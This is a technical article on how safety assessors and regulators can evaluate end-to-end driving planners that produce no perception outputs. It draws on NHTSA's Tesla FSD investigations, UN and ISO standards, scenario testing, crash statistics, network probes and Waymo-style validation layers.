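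The edits themselves can fail. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a test on roadside traffic images, the image editor GPT Image 2 removed vehicles successfully in 90.0% of cases and inserted them successfully in 76.7%. A leftover shadow may keep the planner braking, and if two cameras show the same car, the editor has to remove it from both images. An auditor can estimate the effect of the editing itself by repainting an equally large piece of empty road and measuring how much the plan changes. Tests that remove one object at a time also miss some of the objects the planner relies on. If one car stands behind another, the planner still has a good reason to brake after either is removed, so it may seem to rely on neither.

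Image editing can thus replace CADET's influence score but not its relevance score, because someone still has to decide whether a car should respond to a mailbox, a parked car or a police officer.

### Telling the failures apart

Engineers can identify the first six failures in the table from perception outputs. The others can occur in any end-to-end planner that has the relevant parts, and they are the only ones engineers can test for directly in a perception-free planner.

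| Failure | Cause | What it looks like from outside | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The detector outputs no box | The car drives into the object | The video shows an object without a box |
| False object | The detector outputs a box where there is nothing | The car brakes or swerves for no visible reason | The video shows a box without an object |
| Wrong class | The detector confuses two categories | The car overtakes a queue, or waits behind an obstacle that won't move | The label doesn't match the video |
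| Lost track | The software fails to link boxes between frames | The car brakes late or hesitantly | The box disappears, or returns as a new object |
| Wrong speed | The software misjudges the object's motion | The car brakes late, or for a car that is driving away | The speed doesn't match the object's successive positions |
| Wrong plan despite correct outputs | The planner doesn't make proper use of what the network detected | Any of the above | The outputs match the video, and another planner using them avoids the crash |
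| Object not encoded | The encoder loses it when condensing the image | The car drives into the object | Removing the object from the image hardly changes the scene tokens |
| Object encoded but ignored | Training didn't connect it with a different path | The car drives into the object | The tokens change, but the candidate paths and scores don't |
| Object outweighed by another cue | Past motion, the route command or a target point predicted the expert's path well | The car drives into the object, fails to set off or cuts a corner | The planner responds to the object once the auditor changes the other cue |
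| Spurious reliance | An irrelevant element often coincided with the expert's action | The car brakes or swerves for no visible reason | Removing the irrelevant element changes the path |
| Good path ranked low | The scorer misjudges the candidates | The car drives into the object | The stored candidates include a safe path with a worse score |
| No good path proposed | The decoder never learned a suitable manoeuvre | The car drives into the object | None of the stored candidates is safe |

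## What a safety assessment can measure

Distinguishing one planner failure from another mostly requires evidence from inside the network or from rerunning it on edited images. A manufacturer's engineers can collect this evidence, but outside assessors often have only documents, test results and crash records. Manufacturers and regulators have long organised these materials around what the system detected, so a planner without perception outputs leaves gaps in them.

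### Detection in the older standards

SAE J3016, the standard behind the levels of driving automation, defines a task called object and event detection and response. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the definition, which covers "detecting, recognizing, and classifying objects and events" as well as responding to them. The letter cites the standard's 2021 edition, but the agenda for a UN working group's December 2026 meeting, listed on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, refers to a 2026 edition.

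The definition describes a task that a human or a machine could perform. Human drivers perform it without listing the objects around them, and driving examiners judge them by how they drive. A perception-free planner can therefore perform it too, but an assessor can directly measure only its responses, not its detection or classification.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Manufacturers start from a safety goal, derive requirements from it and allocate each one to a component. For example, the goal might be that the car must not hit a stationary vehicle in its lane. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop. If half a second passes before the brakes act, the car travels another 7.5 m, for a total of 30 m. In a modular system, engineers might allow perception 0.3 s of that half second to output a box for the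 vehicle, planning 0.1 s and the brakes 0.1 s. Each team can then test its component against its own time limit.

For a perception-free planner, a single requirement covers both perception and planning: the planned path must include braking no later than 0.4 s after the vehicle comes within 30 m. An assessor can test this requirement just as well as separate ones, but a failed test doesn't show which part of the network needs repair.

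ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the design can't handle some situation. It requires manufacturers to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness. A low sun behind a white van is a typical example. In a modular system, engineers can follow each step of the failure: the glare washes out part of the image, the detector loses the van, and the planner doesn't brake. With a perception-free planner, they can observe the glare and the failure to brake, but not the step in between. They can still record low sun as a triggering condition, but it is harder to predict which other conditions, such as a wet road reflecting headlights, would have the same effect.

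### What the newer rules require of a learned system

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both ISO standards to machine learning. It requires manufacturers to set safety requirements for the AI system, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, test the system and monitor it in use. UL 4600, first published in 2020 for fully autonomous products, requires a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

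Of the two documents, UL 4600 comes closer to assuming perception outputs, though neither prescribes an architecture. Its items on perception cover the system's "ontology", the set of categories into which it sorts its surroundings, and how accurately it sorts them. The maker of a planner without explicit perception outputs has no such categories to document and would have to justify another kind of evidence.

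The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) in two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it isn't final yet. The United Nations received the text on 28 July (United Nations, 2026), and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the official notice, a period that lasts until at least late January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA (2026) invited public comments on its draft, partly to decide how it might relate to future US rules.

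The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after launch (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Auditors examine the management system, and virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that both instruments rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles already combined tests with safety documentation.

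These summaries include no requirement for a system to output bounding boxes, lanes or traffic-light states. A manufacturer can apparently base its safety case on driving behaviour, and the approval authority must then judge whether that case is sound. The working party that drafted the rules submitted guidance on the necessary evidence to the forum's November 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

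The most likely exception concerns the on-board recorder for automated driving. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changes to the rules on recording "detected objects" (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD*, 2026). If the final rules make a list of detected objects compulsory, a planner without explicit perception outputs will have no such list to record. Its manufacturer could add a separate detector to supply one, but the record would then show what that detector found, which may differ from what the planner responded to.

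Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would serve such a planner better. It requires camera images to be recorded from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a crash, to seven seconds after it. An investigator could then run the same software on the images with and without the other car and compare the planned paths. This works only if the recorder also stores the ego status and route command and keeps the images close to the form the planner received, and if the manufacturer has kept that version of the software. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, says the recorder in an automated driving system (ADS) is meant to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?" Investigators can answer both questions without perception outputs, but they would still lack an explanation of why the system responded that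 way.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

A current US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how regulators use perception outputs in practice. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times, so the UN rules for driverless systems don't apply to it. Countries that apply UN regulations have separate rules for driver assistance, set out in *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). FSD also isn't a perception-free planner. Tesla says the network can produce perception outputs, and the car shows its surroundings to the driver on a screen. The case is still useful here because we can ask how the maker of a perception-free planner would answer the regulators' questions.

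FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The alleged defect is that the visibility system fails to recognise conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warns the driver too late. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, any alert came only immediately before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, an update it began developing in June 2024 may have affected three of the nine crashes.

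NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". That finding depends on a record of what the system detected. Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different faults. An engineer might fix the first by making the network remember the vehicle for longer when glare hides it, but that wouldn't help with a vehicle the network never detected. With a perception-free planner, NHTSA would have the video and the planned path, and could conclude only that the car didn't slow down for a vehicle ahead.

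The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. The table lists those that relate most directly to what the system perceives.

| What NHTSA requested | Could the maker of a perception-free planner supply it? | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths or frequencies at which the sensors work | Yes | None needed |
| Maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | No | Distance at which adding an object changes the planned path |
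| Maximum classification distance in the same conditions | No | Distance at which replacing one kind of object with another changes the path |
| Accuracy of measured relative speed in the same conditions | No | How closely the planned braking follows the other vehicle's speed |
| Time from an obscured view to its recognition, and to the driver alert | Only with a separate visibility monitor | Time from the obscured view in the video to the car's first change of speed |
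| Correct and false results of the visibility failsafes | Only with such a monitor | Share of fog and glare tests in which the car slows in time |
| Comparisons between software versions | Yes | None needed |
| Rendering of the planned path with relevant road users | Only the path | The path drawn over the recorded video |

If Tesla has no metrics on distance and speed, NHTSA allows it to supply comparable test data instead. If it has no such data either, it must describe how it expects detection and measurement to differ from those in clear conditions, and give the basis for that expectation. The maker of a perception-free planner could supply test data if it had run suitable tests. Describing the expected difference would be difficult, because the planner doesn't report detections in fog or in clear air that could be compared.

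### Running red lights

NHTSA's other investigation of FSD, PE25012, concerns traffic violations. When it opened in October 2025, it covered about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Most reports involve cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025) requests a timeline of each crash from Tesla, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system perceived and classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it did so correctly, and, as a separate item, what it planned to do. The maker of a planner without explicit perception outputs could complete only the item on the plan.

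Some cars stopped at the red light and then drove into the junction. They may have misread the light as green, or set off for another reason, such as traffic moving in the next lane. A log of the traffic-light state each car detected can rule out a misreading. Without it, an investigator has to edit the recorded images, for example by removing the traffic in the next lane, and check whether the planned path changes.

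Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. An assessor can check this by driving through the junction repeatedly, whatever the software's architecture, but success there wouldn't show whether the network now handles red lights better elsewhere.

When NHTSA sent its July letter, EA26002 was still open and at the stage that can lead to a recall request. PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation when NHTSA sent its questions in December 2025. These documents describe alleged defects, and none contains a final finding.

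### Testing behaviour in set scenarios

The most obvious substitute for perception metrics is to put the car in a situation and measure what it does. For example, an assessor can place a stationary vehicle in the car's lane, set the fog density and approach speed, and record when the car starts braking, how close it gets to the vehicle and, if they collide, the impact speed. Such tests measure the outcome that matters to people on the road, and they work for any kind of planner.

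Testing the whole system at once requires many combinations of conditions. For example, five approach speeds, four road curvatures, five fog densities, six kinds of lighting, ten kinds of obstacle and five colours make 30,000 scenarios. If the planner receives only a box with a class and a speed, an assessor can test the detector and the planner separately. The detector then needs 1,500 tests to cover every combination of fog, lighting, obstacle and colour, and the planner needs 200 to cover every combination of speed, curvature and obstacle, for a total of 1,700. Separate tests are no longer enough if the planner also receives learned vectors, as in UniAD or Waymo's system, because colour or fog could then affect the path without changing the box. Perception-free planners therefore share this disadvantage with most modern designs that have perception outputs.

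Simulation makes it practical to test 30,000 scenarios, but an assessor has to establish that the rendered images don't themselves cause the failures. NeuroNCAP checked this using detections, which a perception-free planner doesn't output. An assessor can instead render a recorded drive from the original camera positions and compare the path planned from each rendered image with the path planned from the real one. If the paths agree, the rendering is probably adequate for that kind of scene. The comparison requires real images, so it can't be made for a crash that never happened or a viewpoint that no real camera has occupied.

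A car can also pass a scenario test for the wrong reason. A car that slows down in fog whether or not there is a vehicle ahead may stop in time at 10 m/s but crash at 15 m/s. If a car stops at a junction because drivers in the training recordings usually stopped there, the test does not measure its response to a pedestrian on the crossing.

### Pairs of scenes that differ in one element

Comparing a planner's paths in paired scenes can help show what it is responding to. If the planner's car slows equally in fog whether or not a stationary car is there, it is responding to the fog. Auditors can also use paired scenes to trace spurious reliance. The assessor doesn't need to know the correct path, because the test checks only how the path changes between the two scenes. This method, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, also allows simple rules, such as that adding fog should never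 increase the planned speed.

Comparing paired scenes with and without the stationary car can replace the detection distance in NHTSA's letter with a response distance. The response distance is the largest distance at which removing the car changes the planned path more than repainting empty road does.

A response distance isn't a detection distance, since a planner has no need to react to a car that is still far away. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes gently at 2.5 m/s² stops within 20 m. A planner might therefore start to brake at 25 m, however early the encoder picked up the obstacle. Here is how the two measures could develop as fog thickens, with invented figures:

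| Conditions | Range of an explicit detector | Response distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 120 m | 25 m |
| Light fog | 60 m | 25 m |
| Thick fog | 30 m | 25 m |
| Very thick fog | 15 m | 15 m |

The detector loses three quarters of its range before the planner's behaviour changes. The detector's figures would show an assessor that the safety margin was shrinking, but the response distance would not change until the margin was gone.

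Testing at higher speeds reveals more about how far away a planner can detect a car. At 20 m/s, stopping gently takes 80 m, so a planner that can't detect the car beyond 60 m in light fog will brake late in the test. The planner's horizon limits how much distance such tests can cover. At 20 m/s, a path for the next four seconds ends 80 m ahead, and it may not change in response to a car farther away than that.

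For the accuracy of speed measurement, the assessor can vary the speed of the car ahead. If the planner's car travels at v and the car ahead at a constant u, with a gap of d between them, the planner's car needs a steady deceleration of

a = (v − u)² / 2d

to avoid a collision. At v = 15 m/s and d = 30 m, that is 3.75 m/s² for a stationary car and 1.67 m/s² for one moving at 5 m/s. If the planned path brakes at only 1.67 m/s² for the stationary car, it would suit a car moving at 5 m/s. The planner may have misjudged the speed, or it may simply brake gently at first and harder later. An assessor would need to look at the whole path, and at several speeds, before blaming perception.

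As a substitute for classification distance, testers can run the same scene twice, swapping one object for another of similar size, and measure how far the car is from the object when the two paths begin to differ. For example, the car should slow for a pedestrian at the kerb who is about to cross, but not for a post in the same place. If the paths begin to differ only at 15 m, the planner probably can't tell the objects apart any earlier, or doesn't act on the difference.

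Adding fog to an image is harder than adding an object, because the editing software needs the distance to everything in the picture. Real fog reduces the contrast of an object at distance d by the factor e^(−βd), where β is the fog's density. Visibility is the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. When visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, so a car 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 60 m away keeps 17%. An equal haze over the whole image would make the near car too faint or the far one too clear, and the measured response distance would be wrong. Smoke and dust are even harder to add, because their density varies from place to place.

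### Detecting unfamiliar input

A separate monitor could warn the driver, or slow the car, when the images are unlike anything the planner can be expected to handle. Tesla's visibility system is one kind of monitor. In its July letter, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the data behind two parts of that system, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Such a monitor recognises conditions that its developers anticipated and collected examples of. It describes the quality of the view rather than the road users in it, so developers can add it to a perception-free planner without changing how the planner works.

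Another kind needs no examples of bad conditions. It measures how far the present scene is from the training data, often by the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z contains the scene tokens, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how the values vary, individually and together. If there is only one value, with a training average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a new scene at 4.0 has D = 4, so it lies four standard deviations from the average. With many values, D also increases when each value is ordinary but their combination is unusual.

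Because dangerous conditions are rare, most alarms from any kind of monitor can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor gives an alarm in 90% of dangerous minutes and 1% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 minutes, it will give on average about 100 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones. Drivers soon learn to ignore such a warning. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more dangerous minutes.

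NHTSA is examining the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. It asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the system miss more real hazards. The maker of a planner without explicit perception outputs, but with its own monitor, could answer all these questions.

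Unfamiliar input and wrong plans don't always coincide. A bright pink house may be far from the training data but have no bearing on the driving. A wrong plan is more dangerous when the input seems familiar. If the encoder fails to represent a lorry lying on its side, the scene tokens will be nearly the same as for an empty road, and a monitor that uses only those tokens will classify the scene as familiar. A monitor that uses the images could still detect the lorry, but it would also flag many more harmless things, such as the pink house.

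### 300 million miles without a fatal crash

Driving statistics can show that a fleet is safe even if no one can explain what happens inside the network. The fleet must have few crashes over a long enough distance, and that distance is difficult to accumulate.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that none happens in n miles is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, one needs a crash-free distance that would have had a chance of only 5% at that rate:

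e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

According to the rule of three, if cars drive n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that their fatal crash rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate at which people die on US roads, therefore takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo reports 200 million miles, which would show only that the rate is below 1.5 per 100 million even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. The rule also works for scenario tests. If a car completes 100 runs without a collision, we can be equally confident that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such runs.

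One fatal crash during the test raises the required distance to 474 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million. A system whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance, e^(−1.5), of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Even a system whose rate is a tenth of the limit would have at least one fatal crash over that distance about a quarter of the time.

Minor crashes are more frequent than fatal ones, so assessors can measure their rate much sooner. Measuring the rate of an event that happens once per million miles takes only 3 million miles of driving. But a system that rarely scrapes a parked car may still fail to brake for a lorry in fog, so a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones.

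An average over all conditions can also hide a serious weakness in one of them. If one mile in 1,000 is foggy, 300 million miles include 300,000 in fog. If a fleet has no fatal crashes over that distance, its record shows only that its fatal crash rate in fog is below one per 100,000 miles, a limit 1,000 times higher than the limit for all conditions. Crash statistics for the whole fleet therefore could not have settled the question in EA26002.

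### What goes into the statistics

The comparison with human drivers depends on which crashes each side counts. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla's figures in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, relying largely on a Reuters investigation. According to the letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off for its own cars, but crashes that required towing for the national figure. Many crashes that require towing don't set off an airbag. If two equally safe fleets each had 100 crashes that required towing, and 40 of those also set off an airbag, counting 40 for one fleet and 100 for the other would make the first look 60% safer.

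The senators also object that Tesla compares its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features. Another objection is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over eight seconds before hitting it, only NHTSA counts the crash. A severe crash may also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. In EA26002, Tesla described data and labelling limitations that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

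Federal crash reports can't be used to correct such figures, because manufacturers don't have to report how many miles their cars drove. Results from supervised driving also reflect the drivers' interventions.

NHTSA asks Tesla to justify public statements, including its written claim that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because Tesla's global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace, the fleet would complete 300 million miles in 35 hours. But that total covers all Tesla driving, including miles driven by people with FSD switched off. Although those miles can supply recordings of rare situations for training, they aren't evidence that FSD handles those situations safely.

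### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation for 300 million miles assumes that λ stays the same, but a software update can change it. A fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would need 500 days to complete 300 million miles. If the manufacturer updates the software every six weeks, each version covers about 25 million miles. Even without a fatal crash, those miles only show that that version's fatal crash rate is below 12 per 100 million miles.

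Discarding all earlier miles would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. One can write

λ_new ≤ λ_old + λ_worse,

where λ_worse is the rate of fatal crashes that the new version has and the old one would have avoided. The earlier miles limit λ_old. To limit λ_worse, the manufacturer has to compare the versions.

Perception outputs can make that comparison much easier. If engineers change only the traffic-light module of a modular system, they can run both versions on old recordings and confirm that every box and lane is unchanged. New crashes can then arise only where the traffic-light output differs, and the engineers can review those cases. Retraining an end-to-end planner usually changes parameters throughout the network, with or without perception outputs, so any scene could be affected. But if a team retrains only the scorer of a planner like DrivoR,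 for example, the candidate paths stay the same for the same input, and the team needs to examine only the scenes where the new scorer selects a different path.

Engineers can compare the paths that the old and new versions plan in the same recorded scenes. If the paths differ in 1,000 of a million scenes, people can review those 1,000 and look for cases where the new version is worse, which software engineers call regressions. Tesla uses the word frequently in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked how Tesla defines it, whether the definition has changed, and how the company compares versions.

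The rule of three applies to these comparisons too. If reviewers find no dangerous change in a million scenes, the upper bound on the rate of such changes is three per million scenes. If each scene represents a tenth of a mile, that bound is three per 100,000 miles, thousands of times too high to support a claim about fatal crashes. Comparing versions over hundreds of millions of recorded miles would lower the bound, but a recording can't show what would have happened after the new version steered differently.

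A manufacturer could also count miles from earlier versions at a reduced weight. If an assessor gives 200 million earlier miles half weight and adds 25 million from the new version, the total is 125 million. With no fatal crashes, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate is then 2.4 per 100 million miles instead of 12. This result depends heavily on the chosen weight. One half may be too cautious if the new version makes only a small correction to the scorer, but far too generous if the planner has a new encoder, because the new network could fail in scenes that every earlier version handled well.

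## Using perception to check a planner that does not need it

Driving tests and mileage aren't the only evidence a manufacturer can offer. It can also produce perception outputs alongside a planner that doesn't read them, and use them only for checking. Engineers do this in three main ways:

| Arrangement | When it operates | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary perception head, used only in training | During training and in tests before release | Kinds of object that the shared features represent poorly | Anything on the road; whether the planner uses what the head finds |
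| Readout | When engineers examine a scene or a crash | Whether the network's internal vectors contain an object | Whether the plan depended on that object |
| Validation layer | Before the car follows each path | A path that breaks the layer's rules, given what its own perception found | Hazards that its perception misses or its rules leave out |

### Auxiliary perception heads

An auxiliary perception head is trained together with the planner, so its training errors change the encoder they share. TransFuser has such heads, and so does PARA-Drive, which switches them off in the car. Before switching a head off, engineers can run it on labelled recordings and count the objects it misses. If it often misses one kind of object, the shared features probably represent that kind poorly.

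Better object information in the features doesn't guarantee much better driving. Zhang and colleagues tested their perception teachers by checking whether scenes with similar DrivoR tokens also had similar summaries of the boxes, route and path. Training with the segmentation and detection teachers together raised the rank correlation between these similarities from 0.35 to 0.65. The navhard score rose by only 1.1 points, about as much as DrivoR's score varies between training runs. Part of the rise in correlation comes from the measurement, because they compared the retrained tokens after passing them through a projection trained to match those summaries.

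### Readouts for engineers

Tesla's planner doesn't need a list of objects, but Elluswamy said in October 2025 that engineers can prompt the same network for one. He said the network can output 3D occupancy, other objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and explain its decisions in plain language. According to Elluswamy, this helps engineers interpret the network and gives "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system". He also said these outputs can help the network predict the right steering and acceleration, which suggests that Tesla trains at least some of them together with the planner, as auxiliary perception heads.

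A readout in the strict sense leaves the planner unchanged. Engineers freeze the network, run it on labelled scenes, record its internal vectors z, and fit a small model to them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the probability that a car is standing ahead as

p = σ(w·z + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only w and b. If the probe is usually right in new scenes, z contains information about the car.

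That information doesn't have to come from the images. If z also reflects the ego status, the probe may predict a car ahead because the driver has already slowed down. Gagvani and colleagues sorted SMTS's internal features into groups that tend to be active together, and predicted the route command from these groups with 98.3% accuracy. SMTS receives the route command as an input, so this result doesn't show that it perceives anything. A useful control, used in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is to fit a second probe to the raw inputs and count only the first probe's improvement over it.

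Readouts can also be images. *ForeDrive* (2026) freezes its planner's encoder and trains a decoder to reconstruct the camera image from the encoder's features. The reconstructions, which the planner never uses, show the road layout and nearby vehicles, so an engineer can see roughly what the encoder has kept.

If a readout fails, the information may still be there in another form. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) examines a driving model built on a language model, whose planner normally reads a vector from the last layer. When the planner received the corresponding vector from the first layer, its average L2 error was 8.51 m. A small network that translated this vector into the last layer's format reduced the error to 3.47 m, with the planner unchanged. So failing to find the standing car with a linear probe doesn't show that the encoder dropped it.

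### Whether the plan used the information

A correct readout shows that information was available, but planners often fail to act on it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP's imminent-collision scenarios. Both planners output boxes, which show whether they had detected the other vehicle. The study counted the vehicle as detected if the planner's own detector found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. By this measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. With a 70% cut-off, the figures are still 89.3% and 92.5%.

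They call all of these planning failures, which is slightly too broad. The count ignores speeds and forecasts, so a case with a correctly placed box but a wrong forecast would also count as a planning failure.

Their attempt to repair the planners is better evidence. They searched for vehicle movements that would make a copy of each planner's final part crash, calculated a safe escape for each one, and rendered 50 such scenes per planner. Then they retrained only the planning part, keeping the perception part frozen. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's from 28.0% to 12.2%. The frozen features must have contained enough information to avoid about half of the collisions. Look's results also support this conclusion, because its textbook planners drove better than UniAD's planner when using UniAD's perception outputs.

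To test use directly, researchers can change the information inside a network and see whether the plan changes. Jeon and colleagues did this with three driving models that receive the positions of other vehicles instead of images. Their probes located each vehicle one to four seconds ahead, on a grid of 12.5 m squares. For a given square, the probe's weights w form a direction in the vehicle's internal vector g, and moving along it makes the network represent the vehicle as heading for that square:

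g′ = g + αw.

α sets the size of the change, and w is an average over the four forecast times. Some changes moved a vehicle into the ego car's path, and others corrected a wrong forecast. A second probe then read the ego car's plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a model that forecasts the paths of several vehicles.

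So these plans usually depend on the forecasts, but in more than a third of cases the plan didn't change. Perhaps the plan didn't depend on the forecast in those cases, or the later layers don't use the direction the probe found. The cases where the plan did change also need some caution, because a random change of the same size might disturb a plan too.

Jeon and colleagues also found that the imitation model's signal for the area around the ego car became strong only in the last second before a collision. A readout at the moment of impact would have been correct, even though the model had represented the danger too late to avoid it.

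In Gagvani and colleagues' amplification test on SMTS, which uses a camera, a feature's response to an image edit was only weakly correlated with its effect on braking (a correlation of 0.17, accounting for about 3% of the variation).

Written explanations can mislead in the same way. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes two driving models, built on vision-language models, that receive the car's past positions as text. In one example on a straight road, shifting those positions slightly sideways made the planned paths swerve to follow the false history, while the written reasoning stayed correct. An investigator who read only the explanation would have missed the error. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

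### What Waymo deploys, and the replies

A validation layer can prevent a crash as well as help explain one. It checks the path the planner proposes, and if it rejects that path, the car brakes or takes another.

Waymo's version, described in December 2025, is a separate layer in the car that verifies the paths the learned planner generates. Explicit objects and road elements make these checks possible while the car is driving. In August 2026, Waymo called the layer a "hard backstop" that tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and said it was essential for driverless cars at scale. The layer uses AI, not only hand-written rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety bar. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour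 a company with its head start.

In the October talk, Elluswamy objected that modular software loses information, that human preferences are hard to write down in code, and that branching, modular software has unpredictable delays. The loss of information matters much less for a validation layer, because the planner still works from everything the network has. The other two objections still apply, because a layer that takes a variable time to approve a path delays braking, and somebody has to decide whether the layer should allow a car into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

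Elluswamy answers the safety question with testing. Tesla reruns old failures with newer networks in a simulator that generates all eight camera views. In one case, an earlier version drove rather close to a pedestrian who emerged from behind a car, and the newer one moved aside sooner. Engineers can also alter a recording so that another vehicle cuts across. These tests can reveal a fault before release, but they can't block a bad path while the car is driving.

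Wayve, a British company that trains a single network for the whole driving task, argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the classical approach as breaking the problem into components and largely hand-engineering them. But Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, and a 2024 Wayve text about an "Emergency Reflex" that could use additional sensors. The companies' systems may be more alike than their descriptions suggest, but Understanding AI found no details of how Wayve's subsystem works, so it's unclear whether it can reject a path.

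Nvidia and Mobileye both combine learned driving with separate checks. Nvidia says that its DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a classical safety stack in parallel. It says this stack is safety-certified and does its own perception and planning. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, the system also includes a "policy and safety evaluator", whose name suggests that it chooses between the network and the safety stack.

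Mobileye keeps sensing, planning and acting separate. Its *Compound AI* says that core safety principles "don't need to be learned", and the company expresses them as a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its self-driving system also has two independent perception subsystems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, according to I-Connect007's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite*. Each can build a complete model of the surroundings.

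Waymo's crash record doesn't show whether a validation layer is worth having. The company reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, not with its own cars without the layer. Lidar, radar, detailed maps, and large-scale simulation for training and testing could also explain part of the reduction. To isolate the layer's effect, Waymo could log every rejected path and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. Neither of its two posts gives the number of rejections.

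### One in 100,000, or one in 2,000

A validation layer helps most when it fails in different situations from the planner. Suppose the planner misses one hazard in 1,000 and the layer misses one in 100. If these misses are independent, the planner and the layer both miss one hazard in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100).

Now suppose half of the planner's misses come from a cause that also blinds the layer, such as a low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The layer can't help in those cases, and in the rest it still misses one hazard in 100:

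1/1,000 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.000505,

or about one in 2,000. The layer now removes half of the planner's misses instead of 99% of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for modules allows for only a little dependence, but these two systems fail together about 50 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

More generally, if the planner misses a share p of hazards, a share s of those misses has a common cause, and the layer misses a share q of the others, the chance that both miss is

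p × (s + (1 − s) × q).

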